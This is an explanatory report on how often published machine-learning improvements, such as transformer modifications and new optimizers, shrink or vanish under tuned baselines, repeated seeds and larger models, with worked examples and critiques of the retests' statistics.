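# How often claimed machine learning improvements fail under fair comparison or at larger scale

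## What does it mean for a claimed improvement to fail?

Machine learning programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Researchers advance the field mostly by changing methods that already work. They change part of a neural network's structure (its architecture), the rule that adjusts the network during training (the optimizer), or the training data or schedule. Papers proposing such changes nearly always report an experiment in which the new method beats an older one. Jessica's post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes the typical claim as one about performance on unseen data, meaning examples not used in training.

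Independent researchers sometimes retest published improvements under common conditions. Many improvements turn out to be smaller than claimed, absent, or negative. These outcomes have different causes, and a statement such as "most improvements fail" means little unless the reader knows which of them the author counted as failure.

### How researchers train and compare models

Suppose a team wants to train a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. The network has 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The parameters start at random values, and the network trains on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in small batches. After each batch, the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error. The team has devised a new optimizer, Brisk, and wants to show that it beats AdamW, which most developers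 of language models use. AdamW is the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat.

When both runs end, the team measures each model's validation loss, which is its prediction error on text that neither model trained on. Lower is better, and the AdamW model reaches 3.50 while the Brisk model reaches 3.42. A gap of 0.08 is hard for most people to interpret, so the team converts it into a speedup, which is how many times as much training AdamW needs to reach the same loss as Brisk. AdamW needs four billion tokens to reach 3.42 and Brisk needs two billion, so the team announces a speedup of 2. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) calculate speedups for real optimizers in much the same way. They fit a curve to AdamW's loss at several amounts of data, use it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's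 final loss, and divide that by the amount the new optimizer used.

Validation loss takes little compute to measure, but it is only a proxy for what people want from a model. Downstream evaluation instead scores the trained model on tasks such as answering questions. The two measures usually agree, but sometimes they disagree widely. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested sigmoid attention, which changes how a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) weighs the words it has already read. Its validation loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy over twelve tasks was 16 percentage points lower.

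An apparent improvement can also be due to luck. A number called the seed fixes the randomness of a training run, including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. If the team trains the AdamW model again with another seed and changes nothing else, the loss might come out at 3.49 or 3.51. The spread of results when only the seed changes is called the noise floor, and a difference smaller than that is weak evidence of an improvement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 1,000 questions and the one that researchers usually quote. Zhao and colleagues trained their unchanged baseline three times and got average task scores of 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. They concluded that any claimed gain below about half a percentage point was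 within the noise.

The choice of when to stop training also adds noise, because scores vary from one saved copy of a model to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this variation, along with the effects of starting values and data order, in ten models of one billion parameters. The noise matters more when competing methods have similar scores. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) trained eight image-recognition networks repeatedly and found that their ranking varied greatly between trials on an easy set of handwritten digits, but was more stable on a harder set of photographs. A researcher who trains each network only once cannot tell whether the ranking is stable.

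Brisk's gap of 0.08 is well above the noise floor of about 0.02, so luck does not explain it. But the team also had to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that a researcher fixes before training rather than values the model learns from data. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls the size of each nudge. Choosing it takes tuning, which means trying several values and keeping the best. The team tried eight learning rates for Brisk but copied AdamW's from an older paper.

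A fair comparison gives both methods the same data, the same compute and the same tuning effort. The two methods may need different settings. Wen and colleagues found that weight decay, a hyperparameter that pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, likewise says that a comparison between networks with different numbers of layers is fair only if the researcher tunes the learning rate separately for each.

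### Four kinds of failure

**Failure to reproduce.** A second lab downloads the team's code and data, runs them, and does not get 3.42. Researchers use the word "reproducible" for very different things. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and sorts their concerns into eight topics, from whether authors can rerun their own code to how to choose between two models. The narrow sense, that the same data and code should give the same result, is the useful one for this first test. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses the word this way and keeps other words for tests with new data or rewritten code.

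Failing this test is weak evidence against an improvement, because the code may be missing or the description incomplete even when the improvement is real. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to rebuild the results of 255 papers, which succeeded 85% of the time when the original authors helped and 4% of the time when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues note that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help. Passing is also weak evidence that an improvement is real, because a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong number in every lab that runs it.

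**Failure against a tuned baseline.** Suppose the second lab does get 3.42 for Brisk and 3.50 for AdamW. It then tries the same eight learning rates on AdamW, and the best gives 3.43. The gap is now 0.01, which is inside the noise floor. A tuned AdamW needs about 2.2 billion tokens to reach 3.42, so the speedup falls from 2 to 1.1. The original paper's numbers were accurate, but its conclusion was wrong because its AdamW baseline was poorly tuned. Something close to this has happened with real optimizers. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe that several optimizer papers had used for their baseline, changed only AdamW's learning rate, and got a speedup of up to 2 on a model of 100 million parameters. Several of those papers had claimed about the same speedup for their new optimizers.

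A recommendation method called Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN) shows how a published result can be reproduced and still fail a fair comparison. The paper introducing CMN, presented at a leading conference in 2018, reported that it beat every rival on three datasets. The paper gave the best settings for CMN but did not say how the rivals had been tuned. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) reproduced the experiments on all three datasets, then added some simple, older methods, searching 35 settings for each one that had settings to tune. It measured how often the top five recommendations included the item a user had actually chosen.

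| Dataset | CMN | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| Pinterest | 68.7% | 70.2% |
| Epinions | 42.0% | 54.3% |

CMN came first on none of the three datasets. On Epinions, unlike the other two, it beat the tuned methods, but it lost to a rule that recommends the most popular items to everybody. That rule has nothing to tune, and the original paper had left it out. So a baseline can be weak because it is badly tuned or because it is the wrong method to compare against.

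An error in the test can produce the same pattern. Jessica describes a study by Kapoor and Narayanan of four political science papers, each of which claimed that machine learning predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the rankings in all four papers, but also found leakage in each, meaning that information from the test data had slipped into training. After they corrected it, machine learning predicted better in only one. Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish between a reproducible method, where the original code gives the same results again, and a reproducible finding, where a different experimental setup leads to the same conclusion.

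**Failure in another codebase or on another task.** An improvement transfers if it still helps in another codebase, on another task or in a larger model. Suppose Brisk does beat the tuned baseline, but a third lab sees no benefit when it adds Brisk to its own training software or uses it to train a speech recogniser. This can happen even if the original team was careful. Wen and colleagues describe such a case with an optimizer called Sophia. Its creators had tuned the peak learning rate of the baseline, AdamW, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much smaller than it is with full shuffling. With full shuffling, Wen and colleagues found that Sophia gave no significant speedup for models below 500 million parameters.

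**Failure at scale.** Moving to a larger model is also a matter of transfer, but a small experiment may be sound and still mislead about a larger model. Brisk could help at 100 million parameters, do nothing at one billion and hurt at ten billion. Among the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, the largest speedup shrank from 1.4 times at roughly 100 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A curve they fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, one of the best at small sizes, would end slightly behind AdamW at seven billion, but they did not measure this reversal. Zhao and colleagues found that a change called HybridNorm beat their baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, by a margin that survived strict statistical correction, but that training collapsed under all three seeds at three billion. They acknowledge that different hyperparameters might have prevented the collapse.

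### Neutral and harmful changes

A change that fails to improve on the baseline may be neutral, with a result within noise of the baseline, or harmful, with a result worse by more than the noise. Brisk, at 3.42 against 3.43 for a tuned AdamW, is neutral. It would have been harmful if it had ended at 3.60.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters. Six scored better than the baseline by more than the noise, six scored worse by more than the noise, and seven fell within it. With 19 comparisons, the probability that at least one would look significant by chance is about 62% at the usual threshold. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, two changes were still better, five were still worse, and the other twelve were indistinguishable from the baseline in this experiment.

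A "neutral" result therefore means that the test could not distinguish the change from noise, and the change may still bring a small real gain. One combination of changes scored within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters but had the highest score of all at three billion, 1.7 percentage points above the baseline, though this result came from a single seed. Neutral changes also add code to maintain and settings to tune, which is why Google advises adopting a change only when the improvement outweighs the added complexity.

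### What a base rate is

The base rate of failure is the share of a defined set of claimed improvements that fail a defined test, so it can vary widely with the choice of set and test. One set of experiments, on Zhao and colleagues' 19 changes, gives several different counts. If a change must beat the baseline by more than the noise at 1.2 billion parameters, 13 fail. Under the stricter threshold, 17 fail, and 18 fail if the changes must also train successfully at three billion parameters. If failure means doing harm, only six fail, or five under the stricter threshold.

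The choice of which claims to test matters as much. Zhao and colleagues picked changes that already had a published evaluation on a model of at least 500 million parameters and enough public detail for others to implement them. They say their set is neither a census nor a random sample, and they limit their conclusion to it. A laboratory's unpublished ideas haven't been selected this way, so there is no reason to expect them to fail at the same rate.

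### Why the rate matters to a system that changes itself

An AI system that improves its own successor would face this problem with every change considered for the next version. If most of those changes bring no real gain, even a fairly accurate test will accept many useless ones. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 693 training runs of unchanged code, that a test with a single seed and an acceptance floor of 64 optimizer steps would accept about one useless change in seven.

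Each of these is a false acceptance, and it can distort later decisions too, because an adopted change becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. Suppose a lucky seed leads the system to accept a change that actually raises its loss from 3.43 to 3.46. A later change that only undoes the damage will then look like a gain of 0.03, and the system will have recorded two improvements even though its loss is back at 3.43. Accepting only changes that are certain to help would not solve the problem, as Google's guide also warns, because the system would then reject real improvements too. It has to distinguish real improvements from apparent ones reasonably well before it builds on them.

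## How many changes to the transformer hold up when retested side by side?

Two teams, five years apart, each built published changes to the transformer into a single codebase and trained them alongside an unmodified baseline. In both retests, most changes did not clearly beat the baseline. The exact counts are less certain than this overall result, because they depend on how the teams estimated noise, whether they tuned each change and how faithfully they rebuilt it.

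### The parts that researchers change

A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

The attention block lets each token draw information from other tokens. The model computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the key of each token available to it to get a score, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to mix those tokens' values. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and −2 become weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

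The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple function called an activation, and multiplies the result by another matrix. A residual connection around each block adds the block's input to its output, and a normalisation step rescales the vectors to keep their values in a steady range. Most of the changes in the two retests alter one of these parts.

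### The 2021 retest at Google

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why practitioners had adopted so few of the many published changes to the transformer. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in the codebase of T5, a Google language model. Their main results cover 51 variants because some changes have several versions.

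The baseline had 223 million parameters. The team trained every variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. They matched either the parameter count or the compute wherever they could, and kept the hyperparameters fixed, except that they switched optimizer for a few variants that did better with a different one. To measure noise, they ran the first eighth of training five times for each variant. The baseline's loss had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.005 across its five runs.

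Fifteen of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Only six of those also beat it on all four tasks:

- GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU, which replace the activation with a gate that multiplies two transformed copies of the vector together.
- RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation that also made training slightly faster.
- Mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, which hold many alternative feed-forward networks and use only a few of them for each token. They had 648 million and 1.1 billion parameters, for about the same compute as the baseline.

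Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues found useful were minor, added parameters or computation, or had been developed in the same codebase that the retest used. Mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer and a design called Synthesizer all came from that codebase. Changes outside these three groups generally brought no improvement.

The pattern may mean that many improvements depend on details of the software their inventors used. The retesting team may also have had more success with methods it already knew. It included Noam Shazeer, who had proposed the winning gates, and the researchers who led the Switch Transformer and Synthesizer papers. The team had to work from publications when it tested outsiders' methods. It asked the creators of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. That makes widespread coding errors less likely,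 but most of the techniques were not checked by their inventors.

Each task score came from a single training run, and the baseline's score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, may have been low by chance. All eleven variants that finished within 0.01 of the baseline's loss scored higher than it on SuperGLUE. One of them had exactly the same loss as the baseline but scored 75.8 against the baseline's 71.7. Leaving out SuperGLUE would not change the list of six winners, but a reader who looked only at the SuperGLUE scores would conclude that most changes to the transformer help.

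Short runs could also mislead. A change called mixture of softmaxes had a higher loss than the baseline after an eighth of training (2.227 against 2.182) but a lower loss at the end (1.821 against 1.838), though it trained more than a third slower.

The retest has held up well in one respect, because two of the changes that did well in it, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, became standard parts of open language models such as Llama. Zhao and colleagues built both into the baseline for their 2026 retest, so newer changes have to beat a transformer that already includes them.

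### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent asked the same question about mostly newer changes. They count 20 methods, but one is the baseline, so they tested 19 changes, two of which combine others on the list.

They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer, learning rate and initialization, and did not tune these settings for individual changes. A run at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight AI chips. They averaged each model's accuracy over twelve tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

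| Change | Part of the model | At 1.2 billion | At 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | Normalisation | +0.7 | Training collapsed |
| QK-Norm | Attention | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalisation | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Feed-forward | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | Attention | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Attention and feed-forward | +0.3 | +1.7 |
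| Gated Attention + QK-Norm | Attention | +0.3 | Not tested |
| Softmax-Cap | Attention | +0.2 | Not tested |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Attention | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Value-Residual | Attention | +0.2 | Not tested |
| GeGLU | Feed-forward | 0.0 | Not tested |
| DenseFormer | Residual connection | −0.2 | Not tested |
| Diff-Attn | Attention | −0.5 | Not tested |
| LayerScale | Residual connection | −0.9 | Not tested |
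| HyperConnections | Residual connection | −2.0 | Training collapsed |
| AttnRes | Residual connection | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Attention | −6.2 | Training collapsed |
| Sigmoid Attention | Attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

The top six rows are the nominal improvements at 1.2 billion parameters, and the bottom six are the nominal losses. Of the improvements, only Softpick and HybridNorm passed the stricter threshold. The largest gain is under one point, while three changes lose six points or more.

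Hardware does not seem to explain the results. The team retrained the baseline on a different make of chip and got an average score within 0.01 points of the original, although scores on individual tasks rose or fell by up to 2.9 points. They did not repeat this check for the changes that collapsed.

### Loss and task scores disagree

Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both did far worse on the tasks than you would expect from their validation losses. Sigmoid Attention, which replaces softmax with a function that scores each token independently, had a loss 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the tasks. SSMax, which keeps softmax but rescales the scores according to the length of the text, had a loss 3.0% above the baseline's and scored 6 points lower. AttnRes also scored 6 points lower, but its loss was 13% above the baseline's.

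A researcher looking only at loss would have rejected the first two failures, without knowing how much damage they did. Sigmoid Attention's loss was 0.058 above the baseline's, about four times the 0.015 difference between the two baselines trained on different chips. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a ranking by loss alone would have missed both failures, but their results do not fully support this. Loss would have been less useful for identifying the winners, since Softpick and QK-Norm beat the baseline by only 0.008 and 0.012.

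The cause of the gap is unclear. The paper attributes most of Sigmoid Attention's poor result to one task, predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. It reports drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven tasks. Together, these drops would lower the average by at most 11 points, so they cannot account for a fall of 16. The figures for SSMax are also inconsistent.

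A mismatch in text length might explain part of it, because the formulas for both changes include that length. Every validation text was 1,024 tokens long, but many test questions are far shorter, so the model may have been working outside the conditions it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

They also suggest that such gaps are mainly a problem for changes to attention's output. A counterexample in the 2021 retest is transparent attention, which despite its name adds extra residual connections. Its loss was 2% higher than the baseline's, and it scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE. Across all of their variants, Narang and colleagues found that loss predicted the SuperGLUE ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings), and the question-answering ranking less well, at 0.69.

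### How strong the statistics are

Zhao and colleagues judge each change by what they call a z-score, which is its difference from the baseline divided by 0.21 points, the standard deviation of their three baseline runs. Softpick's z-score is 4.5. If the noise really were 0.21 points, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Under the usual assumption of bell-shaped variation, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.11 to 1.3 points. A t-test accounts for this uncertainty and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. The p-value is about 0.06 for one run of Softpick against three of the baseline, and about 0.11 for HybridNorm. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, even before correcting for the 19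 comparisons. Only the three largest losses, those of Sigmoid Attention, SSMax and AttnRes, would remain significant after that correction.

There is better evidence for Softpick, because the team trained it three times. It scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, all above the best baseline run of 48.53%. Comparing these runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Zhao and colleagues report this without a correction, arguing that a test of one method does not depend on how many others are in the catalogue. A correction would be unnecessary if they had decided in advance to test only Softpick, but they chose it for repeated runs because it was the strongest change of its type. Multiplying 0.0053 by 19 to correct for this gives about 0.10, which is not significant.

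The correction may be too strict here. If all methods have roughly the same noise, pooling the three runs each of the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm gives a more reliable estimate of that noise, and Softpick's corrected p-value falls to about 0.01. So the version of Softpick in this retest probably helps at 1.2 billion parameters, but the evidence is much weaker than the published z-score implies. The evidence for the other five nominal improvements is even weaker.

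The noise estimate may also be too low. The paper's main text says that each seed changed both the starting values and the order of the data, but its appendix says that the order stayed the same. If the appendix is right, the estimate leaves out one source of variation.

Softmax-Cap gives a rough idea of how much chance can change a model's score. It limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, but Zhao and colleagues say the limit almost never took effect. The model was therefore nearly the same as the baseline, yet it scored 0.2 points higher.

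### What happened at three billion parameters

The team then trained 12 of the changes at three billion parameters. Three collapsed, two that had done badly at 1.2 billion parameters did badly again, and the other seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of those seven had been within noise of the baseline at the smaller size.

All seven changes beat the baseline, but every comparison used the same single baseline run. Even if none of the changes had any effect, the baseline would finish last of the eight models one time in eight by chance. The sizes of the gaps are better evidence than the number of wins. The seven scores lie within 0.75 points of one another, and the baseline is 0.9 points below the lowest of them. Unless noise at this size is much greater than at 1.2 billion, the baseline run would have to have been very unlucky to produce that gap by chance. At least some of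 the small gains were probably real.

That reading fits poorly with the paper's title, which says that most modifications "still do not transfer". Several changes that failed the strict test at 1.2 billion parameters may have had gains too small for one run to detect. A second or third baseline run at three billion parameters would have helped a lot to settle the question.

The ranking of the seven changes at one size did not predict their ranking at the other. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from sixth to first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, but recalculating it from their published scores gives −0.43. With only seven changes and one run each, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

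Models of both sizes also trained on the same 23 billion tokens, about 19 per parameter for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. The comparison therefore changes both model size and the number of training tokens per parameter.

### Whether the retest used the published methods

For at least four of the 19 changes, Zhao and colleagues built something different from the published methods, so their results for those changes can't count against the published methods.

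The team acknowledges that it tested a simplified version of HyperConnections. The original design runs several residual connections in parallel and mixes them both before and after each block. The shared codebase gave no access to the block's input, so the team used two parallel connections and no mixing before each block. This version's loss of 2.0 points and later collapse are therefore weak evidence about the full design. The team also simplified Selective Attention, which originally carries information about ignored tokens from layer to layer.

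Zhao and colleagues present their Softpick formula as the published one, but it is different. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) subtracts one from each exponential before dividing, and sets negative results to zero. Zhao and colleagues apply softmax and then subtract the average weight. For the scores of 2, 1 and −2 used earlier, the published function gives weights of 0.71, 0.19 and 0, and the retested one gives 0.39, 0 and 0.

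The difference matters because the published function did badly at a similar size. When Zuhri and colleagues introduced it, they found that it matched softmax at 340 million parameters but was clearly worse at 1.8 billion, where accuracy on predicting the last word of a passage fell from 49.4% to 43.5%. They had reused softmax's hyperparameters, and they suggest that better settings or longer training might help. They also had a different aim, which was to remove extreme values inside the network so that the model loses less accuracy when compressed. The best result in the 2026 retest therefore came from a new function and does not confirm the published one.

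HybridNorm is a similar case. The method normalises the queries, keys and values inside the attention block, and Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HybridNorm* that this step keeps training stable. The retest left this step out and normalised the block's input instead, so it tested a reduced version of the method. Its three-billion-parameter model collapsed under all three seeds within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps. The published version trained without trouble in a model of 29 layers, one more than the retest's model, but it had only 543 million parameters, so this does not show that the full method would have remained stable at three billion.

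### The dispute over fixed recipes

Both retests trained nearly every variant with one set of hyperparameters, which may have favored the standard transformer because researchers have spent years finding settings that suit it. A new method that needs different settings starts at a disadvantage, as the Lion optimizer would with AdamW's weight decay.

Narang and colleagues tested this objection by tuning one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the standard settings, it reached a loss of 2.40 early in training, against 2.18 for the baseline. The team tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on 2.40. The better of them reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap but was still worse than the baseline.

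They also argue that a useful change should work without careful tuning. Their other argument is that if settings were the main problem, the shared settings should have suited a few of the methods by chance, yet very few helped. This second argument is weak because the shared settings were not chosen at random. They came from work on the baseline, so they were most likely to suit methods close to it, and minor changes did in fact do best.

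Zhao and colleagues reply that if they tuned each method separately, a difference in results could come from the tuning, which is the confusion they wanted to remove. They add that QK-Norm and Softpick succeeded under the shared recipe. This shows that the recipe did not block every change, but not that it was fair to those that failed, and they concede that other settings might have prevented a collapse.

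Zhuo and colleagues showed that the choice of recipe can determine which version performs best. They trained 550-million-parameter models with different schemes for setting the starting values and measured perplexity, a version of the loss where lower is also better.

| Starting scheme | Standard normalisation | HybridNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.29 | 20.44 |
| Megatron | 20.44 | 20.00 |

HybridNorm would have done slightly worse, perhaps within noise, in a retest that used the normal scheme for both methods, but better in one that used the Megatron scheme for both. Zhuo and colleagues gave each method its best scheme in their main comparisons, which leaves HybridNorm ahead by 0.29.

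Testing with a fixed recipe shows whether a change helps somebody who adds it to an existing system and alters nothing else. It cannot show that the change would fail with equal tuning, which a fair comparison requires. This objection applies most to the largest losses in the 2026 retest, which are the hardest to attribute to noise but might be reversed by different settings or a more faithful implementation. Narang and colleagues recommended testing new changes in several unrelated codebases, which would help separate these causes, but each of the two retests used only one.

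## How much of a new optimizer's reported speedup survives a tuned baseline?

The retests of transformer changes used one set of hyperparameters for nearly every variant. A retest of optimizers can't reasonably do that, because the most important hyperparameters are part of the optimizer. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers tune each optimizer.

Papers introducing optimizers for language models often claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Against a carefully tuned baseline, the best methods have been about 1.1 to 1.4 times faster. Researchers still disagree about whether the gain shrinks as models grow.

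### What an optimizer does

After each batch, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. It uses the same learning rate for every parameter, although gradient sizes vary greatly across a transformer.

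AdamW adjusts for this by keeping two running averages for every parameter: *m*, the average gradient, and *v*, the average squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, its rule is:

new value = (1 − ηλ) × old value − η × m / (√v + ε)

η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is steady at 0.01, *m* and √v are both 0.01 and the parameter moves by about η. A parameter with a steady gradient of 10 also moves by about η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, *m* stays near zero and the parameter barely moves.

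*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) says that AdamW became the default baseline because of this robustness to uneven gradients. AdamW's main drawback is memory use, since the two averages take up about 8 gigabytes for a billion-parameter model.

Some newer optimizers make small changes to AdamW's rule. Others, called matrix-based optimizers, use the fact that most of a transformer's parameters form matrices. The best known, Muon, splits the averaged gradient of a matrix into independent directions and gives them all about the same strength, so the model also learns from directions in which the gradient is weak. Shampoo and SOAP are related methods that need more computation.

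### How a small difference in loss becomes a large speedup

A model's loss is the sum of a floor that more training cannot lower and a reducible part that shrinks with training. Suppose the floor is 2.00 and the reducible part falls as (training tokens)^−0.3. An untuned baseline finishes at 3.00, so its reducible loss is 1.00. A new optimizer finishes at 2.88 on the same data, so its reducible loss is 0.88, which is 12% lower.

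The new optimizer's reducible loss is 0.88 times the baseline's. To match it, the baseline would need *k* times as many tokens, where *k*^−0.3 = 0.88. This gives *k* = 1.53, which the inventors report as the speedup. Another team then tunes the baseline, which lowers its loss to 2.91 and its reducible loss by 9%. The new optimizer's reducible loss is now 0.88/0.91 = 0.967 times the baseline's, so the speedup falls to 1.12. Tuning accounts for the remaining factor of 1.37, since 1.37 × 1.12 = 1.53.

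Small differences in loss matter even more when loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a language model's total loss may fall as slowly as compute^−0.05. At that rate, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute.

### Earlier retests

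Which optimizer wins can depend on which hyperparameters are tuned. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated parts of two studies in which simpler optimizers had beaten Adam, AdamW's predecessor. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam lost again. When they also tuned its other hyperparameters, Adam tied with the simpler optimizers on one image network and beat them on another and on a small language model.

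One of those hyperparameters was ε, which most researchers leave at a tiny default value. The best values Choi and colleagues found spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. If ε is very large, √v hardly matters and Adam behaves almost like momentum, an older method that uses only a running average of the gradient. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum.

Choi and colleagues found that tuned Adam trained a transformer to the target loss in 60% of the steps that momentum needed. Poor tuning had hidden this advantage of Adam, the newer method.

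*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 popular optimizers on eight tasks, with 1, 25, 50 or 75 tuning runs for each. Across more than 50,000 runs, there was no clear winner, and no newer method consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. But the tasks were small, and the only one involving text was predicting the characters of *War and Peace* with an older type of network, so the result is weak evidence about large transformers.

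*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested two optimizers, Lion and Sophia, and four other ways to speed up training. Layer stacking trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. Layer dropping skips some layers at random. The other two methods choose which examples the model learns from.

Several of the original papers compared their method with a baseline that was only partway through training. This is unfair because the learning rate normally falls towards zero over a run, and models perform best only once it has. Kaddour and colleagues gave every method a fixed number of hours and scheduled the learning rate to finish falling within that time. The table shows their scores for T5 on a test of following written instructions.

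| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking beat the baseline with six hours of training, but by 24 hours the baseline had overtaken it. In tests on another model, BERT, the two methods that choose training examples never beat the baseline's validation loss.

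Kaddour and colleagues' conclusion that no method improved task performance at 24 hours is slightly too strong. With BERT, layer stacking scored 79.4 on one set of language tasks, compared with 78.3 for the baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.1 across three seeds, so a small gain remains possible. Lion's poor results may also be specific to this setup, since Wen and colleagues later found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW.

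Some new methods have won under strict rules. In the AlgoPerf competition, entrants train the same networks on the same hardware, and their ranking depends on how quickly they reach a target result. Because the runs are timed, an optimizer gets no credit for taking fewer steps if each step is much slower. Entrants in one track must specify a single hyperparameter search range for all tasks, while those in the other must leave nothing for the user to tune.

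The first competition had 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that a version of Shampoo won the track with tuning, and that Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned decline in the learning rate, won the other track. In newer results, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first and that an entry whose settings made it effectively the same as AdamW came second.

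### Eleven optimizers with thorough tuning

Wen and colleagues concentrated on language models, whereas AlgoPerf covers many kinds of network. They list ten recent optimizers with published speedup claims. The claimed speedup was 2x for eight of them, 3x for one, and 1.4x for SOAP. The team tested AdamW and ten others, including several from this list, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, where 20 is a common rule of thumb for efficient training.

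The tuning had three stages:

1. In six settings with smaller models, they took one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.
2. In six more settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or the amount of data. AdamW had four of these, and Muon had only the learning rate.
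3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from curves fitted to the 12 earlier settings.

For AdamW, the first stage covered eight hyperparameters. In one example, doubling the warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

No optimizer came close to a speedup of 2. For models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based methods gave speedups of about 1.3. Methods that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2. SOAP's original claim came closest to the retested value, and its paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW independently. One would expect this if weak baselines caused most of the exaggeration.

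By 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup over AdamW had fallen to about 1.1 times, and Muon and SOAP were no longer clearly ahead of NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. The remaining gain did not improve accuracy on downstream tasks. After 193 billion tokens, average accuracy over ten tasks was 67.15% for AdamW, 66.98% for Muon and 66.70% for NAdamW, and differences this small could easily be noise.

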